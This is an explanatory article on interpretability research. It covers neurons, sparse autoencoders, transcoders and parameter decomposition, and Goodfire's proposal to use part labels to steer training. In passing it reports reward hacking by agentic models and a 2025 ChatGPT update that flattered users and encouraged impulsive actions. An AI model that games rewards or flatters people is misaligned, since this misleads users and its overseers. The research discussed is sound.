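# Splitting neural networks into named parts and using the names to guide training

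## What it means to split a network into named parts

A neural network is a program that turns an input into an output by a long series of multiplications and additions. A training process sets the numbers used in those multiplications, a little at a time, by comparing the network's output on many examples with the output its developers want. The networks behind chatbots contain billions of these numbers, and the numbers have no labels, so a developer cannot look up which of them make a model polite or good at French. Researchers in the field of interpretability try to work out what the numbers do.

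Some researchers divide a network into parts and label each part with a short description of what it responds to or does. A part can be a neuron, a direction in the network's internal numbers, a piece of one of its weight matrices, or a block of parameters that developers reserved for some purpose. Accurate labels would help people understand a finished model. They might also help people train one, because a developer could read what a piece of training data would change, then accept some changes and refuse others. Much of the work on using labels in training comes from Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools.

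### A small transformer

Most language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token. Suppose the text is "The capital of France is" and, to keep the arithmetic simple, the only possible next tokens are "Paris" and "London".

At each token position, the model keeps a running list of numbers, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. The list has three numbers in this example and thousands in real models. Attention layers bring in information from earlier positions. The other layers, MLPs (multilayer perceptrons), work on one position at a time, and their units are the neurons. *Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024) defines a neuron as a unit that takes inputs from several other units and outputs a single number.

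Suppose that at the word "is" the residual stream holds (2, 1, 0). The first number is 2 because an attention layer picked up the word "France". A neuron multiplies the first number by 1 and the others by 0, so its activation is 2. It then adds 2 times its fixed vector, (0, 0, 0.5), to the residual stream, which becomes (2, 1, 1). Neurons in full-sized models work in much the same way. Each adds its activation times one fixed vector to the residual stream, as Shone and Dunlap (2026) of Anthropic explain in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*.

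The multipliers 1, 0, 0 and the list (0, 0, 0.5) are weights, which stay the same for every input until training changes them. The neuron's output of 2 and the contents of the residual stream are activations, which the model computes again for each input.

The model now scores "London" by the second number and "Paris" by the third. Both are 1, so each gets a probability of 50%. The real text continues with "Paris", and the training loss, a measure of how bad the prediction was, is −ln(0.5), or about 0.69. A gradient is the direction and rate at which the loss changes as one of the model's numbers changes. For the third number in the residual stream it is −0.5, which means that raising the number would lower the loss. The activation of 2 multiplies the weight of 0.5 that feeds this number, so the gradient for that weight is 2 × −0.5 = −1. Training moves each weight a small step against its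 gradient. With a step size of 0.1 the weight goes from 0.5 to 0.6, the neuron adds 1.2 where it used to add 1, and the probability of "Paris" rises to about 55%. (Other weights would move in the same step. The example holds them still.)

### What the stages of training do

Developers repeat that step a vast number of times, in stages that differ mainly in where the loss comes from. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token across an enormous body of text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses the same loss on example answers for the model to imitate. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, and raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other, measured against a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers or carries out tasks, something scores them, and training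 makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model can learn to get a high score without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes this as a growing problem with models that act as agents.

In every stage, the training signal becomes a gradient on the weights, and the gradient does not record what the developers intended. For example, if the preferred answer in a DPO pair is more accurate but also longer and warmer in tone, training will push the model towards all three qualities unless other pairs cancel some of them out.

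Developers usually discover such side effects afterwards. In April 2025 an update to ChatGPT made it flatter users extravagantly and encourage impulsive actions. Goodfire's chief executive, Eric Ho, discusses the case in the company's *On Optimism for Interpretability*. OpenAI's expert testers had said before release that the model felt "off", but they could not trace that impression to anything inside it, and the problem became clear only when users reported it. Developers usually respond to such problems by changing the data or the rewards, then retraining and re-evaluating the model.

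### The proposal

In *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, a February 2026 Goodfire essay, chief scientist Thomas McGrath calls this routine "guess-and-check". His alternative, "intentional design", starts by splitting the model into distinct parts and attaching a meaning to each. The developer uses these meanings to see what a datapoint would change in the model by default, then intervenes on training to alter what the model learns. For instance, a model trained on a maths solution written in pirate-speak might learn the maths without the accent.

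In the small transformer, a developer might label the third number of the residual stream "the answer is Paris". The gradient of −0.5 on that number would then mean that training on this example makes the model more likely to answer "Paris". That is harmless, but it would be more interesting if an example meant to teach arithmetic produced a gradient on a number labeled "agree with the user".

McGrath borrows a distinction from control theory. An open-loop controller acts without measuring the result, like a heater on a timer, while a closed-loop controller measures and corrects as it goes, like a thermostat. Ordinary training is mostly open-loop with respect to what a model learns, although developers watch the loss and run evaluations along the way. Intentional design would put the measurement inside the training loop, at each datapoint. It does not involve writing a network by hand. McGrath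 expects most of the early benefit after pretraining, when most of the model's internal structure has formed and there is something to label.

Most of this does not exist yet, as McGrath's essay makes fairly clear. McGrath writes that current techniques can shape "relatively simple behaviors" and describes the essay's own way of reading gradients as somewhat hacky. Perhaps the hardest problem, according to McGrath, is that meanings drift during training, so a label that was accurate at the start may no longer be accurate by the end. There is also a dispute over whether interpretability tools that guide training can still serve as an independent check on the result.

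Goodfire has a large financial stake in the idea. It published the essay on 5 February 2026, the same day that *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* announced its $150 million funding round at a valuation of $1.25 billion. It sells a product, Silico, to developers of language models and to life scientists, among others. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* listed Goodfire as one of four outside groups that would assess OpenAI's models and safeguards from inside the company. The same month, The Information published a report about Goodfire, *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. These interests don't make Goodfire's results wrong, but they make it worth knowing, for each result, who ran the experiment and whether anyone else has repeated it.

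Two large interpretability teams have moved away from trying to fully reverse-engineer models. Google DeepMind's team has turned to more immediately useful problems, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Anthropic's team has made a similar shift over the past year, according to Lindsey (2026) in *Interpretability team priorities update*. These shifts count less against the proposal than they might seem to, because Lindsey's reasons are mostly about urgency, such as the need to investigate real incidents of misbehaviour, and the team still aims to anticipate how training will shape a model's alignment.

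### Neurons, features and superposition

The neuron is the obvious candidate for a part because the network already computes with neurons. Some also look easy to name. For example, a neuron in an image model may activate for cats and not for other things, a property that Meta AI (2020) calls class selectivity. But researchers repeatedly found polysemantic neurons, which respond to things with no apparent connection. The most famous one, in the image model InceptionV1, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

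The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving the concepts overlapping directions. For example, a network with two neurons can represent cats, cars and violins with directions 120 degrees apart: (1, 0) for cats, (−0.5, 0.87) for cars and (−0.5, −0.87) for violins. A picture of a cat sets the two neurons to (1, 0). A later layer checks for each concept by multiplying the activations by that concept's direction, entry by entry, and adding the results. It gets 1 for cats and −0.5 for each of the others, so if it treats negative results as zero, only cats register. A picture of a cat and a car sets the neurons to (0.5, 0.87), and both concepts register at only half strength. So the scheme works well as long as the concepts seldom occur together.

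Each concept in this example has its own direction, which interpretability researchers call a feature. Neither neuron represents a single concept, since one goes up for cars and down for violins, and the other responds to all three concepts. If real networks are like this, labelling neurons is close to hopeless, and researchers have to find the features first, usually by training a second network (typically a sparse autoencoder) to separate them.

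In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire reopened the question of whether real networks are like this. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argued that the field had misread its own evidence, some of which Cammarata had helped to produce. The essay reinterprets the cat-and-car neuron as responding to a V shape that cat faces and cars share. From preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive and negative activations, counted separately) have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started reported that about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable. Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% figure depends on the chosen thresholds, including what counts as one job.

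*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper from the same company, reports firmer measurements from a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of expert neuron activations on each forward pass raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. An independent group, inneratom-ai (2026), then ran a similar test on 23 open models in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*. It found that larger models need a smaller share of their neurons on each token but a larger number. In the Gemma 3 family, the count rises from about 14,000 in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest. The number seems more important than the share for guiding training, because no person can read 286,000 labels for one token. Any scheme built on neurons would therefore need software to sort and summarise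 the labels.

Some of the support comes from outside Goodfire. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts to the residual stream at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Others remain unconvinced. Chris Potts of Stanford considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of top models' inner workings, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. Neurons look like better candidates than they did in 2023, but it is too early to say that they are the right unit. The proposal for training would work with any parts that have true labels, whether or not those parts are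 neurons.

### Three claims that can come apart

Whatever the unit, the proposal relies on three claims:

- The split reflects how the network works, so that the parts are things the network itself uses.
- The label is true of the part.
- Acting on the label changes training in the way the developer intended.

It is easy to mistake evidence for one of these for evidence for the others. In the small transformer, someone might propose that the sum of the first two numbers in the residual stream is a part, and find that it is high whenever the text is about European capitals. The label would predict the sum's value well, but no weight in the model uses that sum. A developer who raised it by raising the second number would make "London" more likely without changing the neuron's activation. Something like this may have happened in the early literature. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues,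 2020) showed a car feature that appeared to spread into a set of dog neurons, as if the network were storing it there for later layers to recover. Cammarata now reports that nothing later in the network uses that combination.

The split can also be sound while the label is wrong. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds the token "John" in two unrelated contexts, a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The network plainly uses this neuron, but the neuron's automated label, which describes the text that activates it, does not mention "John". A developer who searched the labels for "John" would miss the neuron, and one who read its label during training would not learn what the neuron would add if it were strengthened.

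Even a real part with a true label may be useless for steering. Suppose the developer does not want the model to learn the "Paris" answer and deletes the gradient on the third number of the residual stream. Training can still lower the second number, which scores "London" and has a gradient of +0.5, from 1 to 0.8. The probability of "Paris" then rises to 55%, just as it did before. McGrath reports the same problem in real models: if a model needs a concept to fit the data, removing one direction from the gradient eventually fails, because the model learns another way to express the concept. Research on unlearning, which tries to make a model forget hazardous material, offers related evidence. Shone and Dunlap found that most of the unlearning methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. Those methods mostly did not act through labels, so this is only indirect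 evidence, but it shows that a lower test score can mislead a developer about what training has done.

The reverse case is awkward for McGrath's proposed test of interpretability, which is whether the tools make training produce the desired results. A developer might suppress a part labelled "flattery" that really responds to exclamation marks. If the flattering answers in the training data are full of exclamation marks, flattery may well fall in the next evaluation, and the label will seem correct. The mistake would show up only later, on data where the model flatters people without exclamation marks.

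## Splitting a network's activations into features

Many interpretability tools today rely on features, and few use neurons. The usual tool for finding features is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which rewrites the activations at one place in the model as a sum of features. A transcoder approximates a whole layer, and its features describe what the layer does to its input.

The move away from neurons accelerated in 2023. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Anthropic (2023) argued that neurons are not a natural unit for human understanding. One neuron in its small language model responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on the same model's activations produced features that were much easier to name.

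### How a sparse autoencoder works

Let x be the list of activations at one point in the model. Each feature i in the SAE's dictionary has a direction that it reads, eᵢ, and a direction that it writes, dᵢ. The encoder computes how active each feature is:

$$f_i = \max(0,\; e_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

Here bᵢ is a threshold that training sets. The decoder then adds the active features together, plus a constant c, to get a reconstruction of x:

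$$\hat{x} = c + \sum_i f_i d_i$$

Training minimises a loss with two terms, the squared error and a penalty on the total activity of the features:

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The penalty pushes most features to zero on any given input, which is what "sparse" means here. Each dᵢ has length 1, because otherwise training could shrink the penalty to almost nothing by making the directions long and the feature activations tiny. Many recent SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the k largest feature activations, a variant called TopK.

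The two-neuron network from the previous section has directions (1, 0) for cats, (−0.5, 0.87) for cars and (−0.5, −0.87) for violins. Suppose an SAE uses those three directions for both reading and writing, with the thresholds and the constant at zero and λ at 0.1. A picture of a cat and a car has activations (0.5, 0.87). The encoder computes 0.5 for each of the cat and car features and −1 for the violin feature, which it replaces with zero. The reconstruction is 0.5 × (1, 0) + 0.5 × (−0.5, 0.87), or about (0.25, 0.43), half the actual activations. The squared error is 0.25 and the penalty is 0.1, so the loss is 0.35.

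Training can improve on this by changing the directions the features read along. If the cat feature reads along (1, 0.58) and the car feature along (0, 1.15), both come out at 1, the reconstruction is exact and the loss falls to 0.2. Both features still work on a cat alone or a car alone. But a picture of a cat and a violin has activations (0.5, −0.87), so the cat feature reads 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 and the SAE misses the cat. The change still lowers the average loss if cats with cars are common in the training pictures and cats with violins are rare. An SAE's features therefore depend on the data as well as on the model, and a developer who trains an SAE on web text and then uses it to inspect an unusual fine-tuning dataset should expect it to miss some features.

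### What a transcoder adds

An SAE describes what is present in the activations at one point in the network, but not how they were computed. In the small transformer of the previous section, the residual stream held (2, 1, 1) after the neuron had acted. An SAE trained at that point might find a "Paris" feature, but it couldn't show that the third number is 1 because the layer detected "France" in the first number.

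A transcoder has the same encoder and decoder, but it reads the activations that go into an MLP layer and learns to predict the layer's output. *Tracing Feature Circuits* (nuppal, 2026) trained transcoders to replace every MLP layer of the small model GPT-2, along with separate versions for attention. In the small transformer, a transcoder feature could read along (1, 0, 0) and write along (0, 0, 1), which amounts to "if the text mentions France, make Paris more likely".

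Researchers can also calculate how strongly one transcoder feature feeds another in a later layer by multiplying the direction that the first writes by the direction that the second reads. This "virtual weight" is the same for every input, but many of these connections are meaningless. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, explain that features that never occur together can still have a large virtual weight between them, because all features share the same narrow residual stream. Their team had earlier found that many virtual weights in Claude 3.5 Haiku went unused across millions of tokens.

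Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, found that transcoder features scored higher than SAE features on automated tests of how easy they are to describe. The imitation is far from perfect, though. Anthropic's circuit-tracing work of 2025 replaced a model's MLP layers with a transcoder whose features could write to several later layers, and the substitute predicted the same next token as the original on only about half of the prompts. (Whether splitting the weights directly does better is a matter for the next section.)

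### How the split goes wrong

Researchers choose how many features a dictionary has, and a larger dictionary tends to break a broad feature into narrower ones, which is called feature splitting. In Anthropic's 2023 model, a single feature for base64 (a way of writing binary data as text) became three in a larger dictionary, including one for digits and one for letters. Splitting is fairly harmless if the narrow features add up to the broad one, since a developer can group them. But the number of concepts a datapoint affects is undefined until someone chooses the dictionary's size.

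Absorption is worse, because it makes a label wrong. Suppose the activations for the word "short" are the sum of two perpendicular directions of length 1, one for words that start with S and one for this particular word. Two separate features reconstruct the sum exactly, at a penalty of 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. A single feature that points halfway between the two directions also reconstructs it exactly, but its activation is 1.41, so the penalty is only 0.14. Training therefore favours a "short" feature that contains the S direction, and the general feature stays at zero on that word. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found this pattern in working SAEs, where a feature that looked like "starts with S" did not activate on "short". This could easily happen with behaviours that matter more. A developer who blocked a feature labelled "agrees with the user" would miss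 any agreement that had been absorbed by a narrower feature, such as one for political questions.

SAEs also leave out part of the activations. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best SAEs of the time into a language model's residual stream made the model predict text about as badly as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. Papers had tended to report the loss on a linear scale, which obscured this because a rise from 1.5 to 2.0 looks the same as a rise from 4.5 to 5.0 but is far more serious. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind pointed out in reply that the conversion to compute is rough. Still, the gap is a problem for guiding training, because gradients act on all of the activations, including the part the features leave out, and changes to that part have no label.

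In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether the features of an SAE form a complete list and whether each one is indivisible. To test completeness, they moved features from larger SAEs into smaller ones. Some of these could replace existing features, but others improved the reconstruction when added, so the smaller SAE had missed information. To test indivisibility, they trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. It split a feature for Einstein into parts for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". With 2,304 such parts, about four of them used per feature, the second SAE explained roughly 55% of the variance in the original directions. This is evidence against treating an SAE's features as indivisible, but too much variance is left unexplained to conclude that they are only combinations of simpler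 features.

Paulo and Belrose (2025) ran a simpler test in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained SAEs on the same model and data, changing only the random starting weights. They matched the features of two SAEs in pairs as closely as possible, and counted a pair as shared if both its reading and writing directions were close (a cosine similarity above 0.7). For SAEs with about 131,000 features, trained on an MLP layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared. Older SAEs, which use a sparsity penalty, shared more features between runs than TopK SAEs did.

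In a position paper on feature consistency, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) replied that researchers should treat agreement as an engineering goal. With suitable design choices, they got an average similarity of 0.80 between matched features of TopK SAEs. This result conflicts with the earlier figure less directly than it seems to, because it is an average over all pairs, while the earlier figure counts only pairs above a threshold.

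Despite the 30% figure, the other 70% of features may still be accurate, because two dictionaries can describe the same activations correctly and pick out different things. But the list of concepts a developer sees for a given datapoint depends partly on the random seed. A harmful lesson might appear as one clear feature in one dictionary and be spread over twenty in another. Running two SAEs and comparing what they flag would be an easy precaution.

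### SAE features against simpler tools

These problems would matter little if SAE features worked better in practice than the alternatives. For detecting a concept, the main alternative is a probe, a small classifier trained on labelled examples to detect the concept from a model's activations. For changing behaviour, the main alternative is a steering vector, a direction added to the activations to make a concept more or less present in the output. One common way to compute a steering vector is to subtract the average activations on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it.

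In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team compared SAEs with probes for detecting harmful intent in user prompts. Ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect, even on kinds of prompt absent from their training data. Probes that could use only a few SAE features fitted the training data but did clearly worse on new kinds of prompt. Retraining the SAEs on chat data closed about half of the gap. Probes trained on the SAE's reconstruction also generalised worse than probes trained on the original activations, which suggests that the SAE had lost relevant information. The team then gave basic research on SAEs a lower priority but kept them as one tool among several.

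In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested SAE-based probes on 113 datasets, under conditions that should give SAEs an advantage, such as very little data, noisy labels and a shift between training and test data. The SAE-based probes sometimes performed best on an individual dataset. But adding them to a pool of ordinary methods and picking the best method for each dataset did not reliably beat doing the same without them.

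AxBench, a benchmark by Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), tested detection and steering on two Gemma 2 models, using concepts drawn from the labels of public SAE features. The detection score is the chance that a method ranks a text with the concept above a text without it. The subtraction recipe scored about 0.94 and SAEs about 0.70. Steering was scored from 0 to 2. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored about 0.89, the paper's own trained steering method 0.54, and SAE features 0.17.

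The steering result depends a good deal on how one picks the feature. AxBench matched features to concepts by their labels, which describe the text that activates a feature. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) argued in *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features* that a feature that detects a concept often does little to produce it in the output. When they dropped features with a weak effect on the output, steering improved two- to threefold and became competitive with supervised methods. So a fair part of AxBench's steering gap probably comes from choosing features by label rather than from the features themselves.

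A different reply, *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025), accepts the results but narrows the claim. It argues that the benchmarks all begin with a concept that somebody has already named. A probe needs labelled examples of that concept, and an SAE does not. Probes are therefore the better choice for detecting a known concept, but they can't help find an unknown one. This seems right, and it fits what Goodfire staff said in the podcast *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*, where they discussed why SAE features sometimes do worse than classifiers trained on raw activations at detecting hallucination, harmful intent and personal data.

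In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steers a language model towards four different tasks, depending only on how strongly it is added. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each steer for one task and whose sum steers for an unrelated third. Both results conflict with the usual picture, in which a vector's direction represents a concept and its length represents how much of the concept is present. Hewitt optimised these vectors to behave strangely, so directions from an SAE might not share these problems, but Hewitt replies that nobody has given a good definition of a "natural" direction that would exclude the optimised ones. The experiments show that a label checked at one strength may be false at another, which is a reason for caution when training pushes a feature well outside its usual range. They don't show that ordinary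 features change meaning at ordinary strengths.

### The return to neurons

The 2026 work on neurons is appealing given these difficulties, because if neurons are good enough, nobody needs a dictionary. Cammarata's experiment on image models is arguably better evidence about superposition than the 90% estimate for a language model.

When researchers first studied InceptionV1, they could interpret almost none of the neurons in its last layer. Cammarata retrained the model with later improvements to the architecture, keeping the same size and training data, and reports that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer are now easy to interpret. Cammarata then trained versions across a 300-fold range in size. According to Cammarata, the smallest versions are coarser but not more mixed, with one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger version has several. If superposition were the explanation for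 the uninterpretable neurons, the smallest versions should be the most mixed. These results rely on Cammarata's own judgement of what counts as interpretable and come from an informal essay about a fairly old kind of image model, so an outside replication would be valuable.

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixed neurons to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron that detects one pattern extends to related patterns during training. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", extended to "diy" and then to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". These inputs look unrelated to someone who examines the neuron only at the end of training. Other neurons looked mixed because of limits in the analysis tools. A neuron for the Titanic seemed to respond to unrelated things because it often activates when "boat" is about to come next, which an analysis of the preceding text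 could not reveal.

Shone and Dunlap looked at what neurons write and paid less attention to what activates them. To read a neuron's output they used the J-lens, which estimates how a small nudge to the residual stream at one layer changes the model's final prediction, on average over many texts. (Elie, in *J-space, open models*, gives a plain account of the method.) They then checked their readings by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers, and reported three things:

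- A neuron rarely writes two unrelated concepts at the same time (the 1% figure from the previous section).
- What a neuron writes keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers.
- Making a model get a fact wrong usually takes changes to many neurons, but those neurons mostly stand for concepts related to the fact.

The words "at the same time" matter because a neuron can pass this test even if it looks mixed from its inputs alone. The "John" neuron from the previous section passes easily because it writes the same thing in both of its contexts. The 1% figure and Cammarata's 90% therefore measure different properties, so one does not confirm the other.

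The "John" neuron also shows why the sign of an activation matters. In Llama and many other current models, a neuron's activation is the product of two numbers. The first is a gate, which lets positive values through and squashes negative ones to nearly zero. The second can have either sign. If the gate's input is 3 and the second number is 2, the activation is about 5.7, and the neuron adds 5.7 times its fixed vector w to the residual stream. If the second number is −2, the neuron adds −5.7w, which pushes the model the opposite way. The two cases can occur on quite different texts and should have separate labels, which is why Cammarata counts poles. The "John" neuron's gate is open only when the activation is negative, so in practice the neuron adds a negative multiple of w, and anyone who interpreted w itself would get the neuron's effect backwards. During training, the same mistake would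 make a datapoint that strengthens the concept appear to weaken it. SAE features avoid this problem because their activations cannot go below zero.

At least part of this has independent support. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that MLP neurons describe a model's computation about as sparsely as SAE features do, and that about a hundred neurons can be enough to control behaviour on a simple task. Arora and Wu, who also led the work on AxBench, do not work for Goodfire.

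Tigges and colleagues add that neurons have most of their influence when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. This suggests that a label only needs to be right about strong activations. However, the paper's headline figure of 92.2% left out a "shared expert" that processes every token. When inneratom-ai included it, the same rule kept about 18% of the active neurons, not the 7.8% that the headline figure implies. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai found that neurons looked selective largely because the router, which decides which sub-networks see a token, had already sorted the tokens. It has not run that check on the model that Goodfire tested.

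Nobody outside Goodfire has tested whether these findings hold on unusual text. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asks which documents the results are based on and proposes harder tests using jailbreaks, gibberish and patterns that a model must learn from the prompt. Fine-tuning data can be unusual in similar ways, so these tests would be directly relevant to using neurons in training.

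The argument from superposition seems weaker for neurons and largely intact for the residual stream. A residual stream with 4,000 numbers has room for far more than 4,000 directions that barely overlap. Two random directions have a typical overlap of about 0.016, and a hundred concepts present at once would disturb the reading of another by about 0.16, which a model can tolerate. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) argues that models do compress concepts this way in the residual stream, where space is limited, but not in the MLP neurons. Linsefors's reasons are that doing it everywhere would create too much noise and that correcting the errors would take too many resources. Linsefors also notes that Goodfire's method for splitting weights finds fewer active pieces in the MLP layers than there are neurons.

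The question remains open even within Anthropic. Three months before Shone and Dunlap, Turner and colleagues still described neurons as mixed and a learned dictionary as one of the remedies. On balance, the old evidence no longer justifies dismissing neurons, but finding a direction in the residual stream still requires some method.

### Choosing a unit for guiding training

Neurons are made of weights, which is an advantage for training that benchmarks rarely cover. A gradient step changes a neuron's input and output weights, so a developer can measure the change in each neuron or freeze a neuron altogether. Using neurons also leaves no unlabelled reconstruction error within the MLP layers, and requires no second network whose random seed could change the list of features. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in several fine-tuned models with its counterpart in the original. They found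 that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons learned in pretraining, and that the comparison helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. If fine-tuning generally reuses these functions, labels written beforehand would remain useful for at least part of it. Shone and Dunlap also found that steering with neurons works about as well as steering with trained methods, but that neurons usually detect harmful text less well than trained classifiers.

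However, a broad trait such as flattery may involve thousands of neurons, and a large model needs hundreds of thousands of them for a single token. SAE features are better suited to a first look at a dataset. Goodfire's essay on intentional design used them to break down what a maths solution written in pirate-speak would teach a model. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) used them to find the concepts that separate preferred from rejected answers, then allowed for several tools, including probes and steering vectors, to act on those concepts. Finding concepts first and acting on them separately agrees well with the 2025 comparisons. It also limits the damage from a bad dictionary, because a person can check a suspicious concept against the data before anyone intervenes on it.

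Transcoders suit more specific questions about how a model gets from one concept to another, such as whether training has created a new route from "the user is upset" to "agree with the user". But a transcoder imitates the layer as it was when the transcoder was trained. If fine-tuning changes the layer, someone has to retrain the transcoder or at least check how far the layer has drifted. SAEs share this problem to some degree.

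Developers may well end up using several kinds of unit at once, as Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, predicts in the Cognitive Revolution episode *Thinking in Silico*. For the residual stream, Balsam favours features that each span several dimensions. A rabbit feature, for example, might hold the ears in one place and the face in another. Balsam considers MLP layers fairly sparse and tractable already, but expects splitting the weights to work best for attention layers, which have no MLP neurons to use instead.

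## Splitting a network's weights into components

Parameter decomposition splits a model's weight matrices into parts that add up to the original matrices. Training changes these weights, which SAEs and transcoders do not contain. A developer can delete a part by subtracting it from the model, and could in principle read each gradient step as a change to particular parts. In *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, Christensen and Riggs (2025) summarise the argument that the weights are a natural place to look for a model's mechanisms if gradient descent encodes them there.

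Goodfire does most of the work on parameter decomposition. So far the method has worked fairly well on one small language model, but an outside test on larger ones went badly. Cammarata's findings on neurons also suggest that it may not be necessary for MLP layers.

### One matrix, split two ways

Suppose a layer multiplies its input by a two-by-two matrix, and only two inputs ever reach it: (1, 1) when the text is French and (1, −1) when the text is code. One way to split the matrix is

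$$\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\1&3\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2\\2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&1\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\end{pmatrix}$$

Each term is a subcomponent, a rank-one matrix that reads one direction (the row) and writes one direction (the column). On French text, the left-hand subcomponent reads 1 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 2 and writes 2 × (2, 2) = (4, 4), the layer's whole output. The other reads 1 − 1 = 0 and writes nothing. On code, the left-hand subcomponent writes nothing and the other writes the whole output. A developer could therefore subtract the French subcomponent without changing the layer's output on code.

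The matrix also splits into its two columns, so that one subcomponent uses only the first input number and the other uses only the second. These subcomponents add up to the same matrix, but the layer needs both on every input, so neither has a distinct function. A good split must add up to the original matrix and also use few subcomponents on each input.

Even that leaves a loophole. If we add two more subcomponents to the French-and-code split, both reading (1, 1) but one writing (5, 0) and the other (−5, 0), they cancel, and the total is still the original matrix. On French text they write (10, 0) and (−10, 0). Removing both leaves the output at (4, 4), but removing only the positive one changes it to (−6, 4). The pair would therefore pass a test that switches off all the supposedly unneeded subcomponents at once, even though deleting either one alone would wreck the layer's output on French.

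The current method therefore requires that unneeded subcomponents be removable in any combination, wholly or partly. Under this rule, both members of the cancelling pair count as needed on French text. Training penalises needed subcomponents, so getting rid of the pair lowers the penalty.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) give a more extreme case in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. The decomposition has one component for every training example, which reproduces the model's output on that example and counts as needed nowhere else. A final component makes the sum equal the network's original weights. With every unneeded component switched off, the reconstruction is perfect, but the components are a lookup table that has nothing to do with how the model works. Leaving a few of the unneeded components switched on would reveal this.

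The rule also lets explanations for different inputs be combined. If one set of subcomponents is enough for one input and a second set is enough for another, a model containing both sets should still handle both inputs. A developer who changes a part because of what it does on one dataset relies on something like this, because the rest of the model has to keep working as before.

### From toy networks to a language model

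The first method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), came out in early 2025. Each of its components was as large as the whole network, so splitting a network into a thousand components took about a thousand times the memory. For each input, APD used gradients to estimate which components mattered, kept a fixed number of them, and trained those to reproduce the network's output. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) pointed out that nobody would know in advance how many components to keep for a real model, and that gradients are often a poor guide to the effect of removing a component.

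Their replacement, SPD, used rank-one subcomponents, each within a single matrix, and needed far less memory. It also learned to predict how removable each subcomponent was on each input, then tested those predictions by removing random amounts of the subcomponents. SPD recovered the known mechanisms of several toy networks, including two on which APD had struggled. Christensen and Riggs applied SPD to one layer of GPT-2 small, but nobody had yet split a whole language model.

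Random removal turned out to be too weak a test. Suppose 100 unneeded subcomponents each shift some output by 0.1, half of them up and half down. Removing a random amount of each leaves a total shift of about 0.3, because most of the shifts cancel. An optimiser that keeps every upward shift and removes every downward one produces a total shift of 5. Adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD, 2026) adds such an optimiser to training, along with a penalty on subcomponents that do several unrelated jobs.

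### How VPD works

VPD begins by writing each weight matrix as a sum of subcomponents plus a remainder:

$$W=\sum_c U_cV_c^\top+\Delta$$

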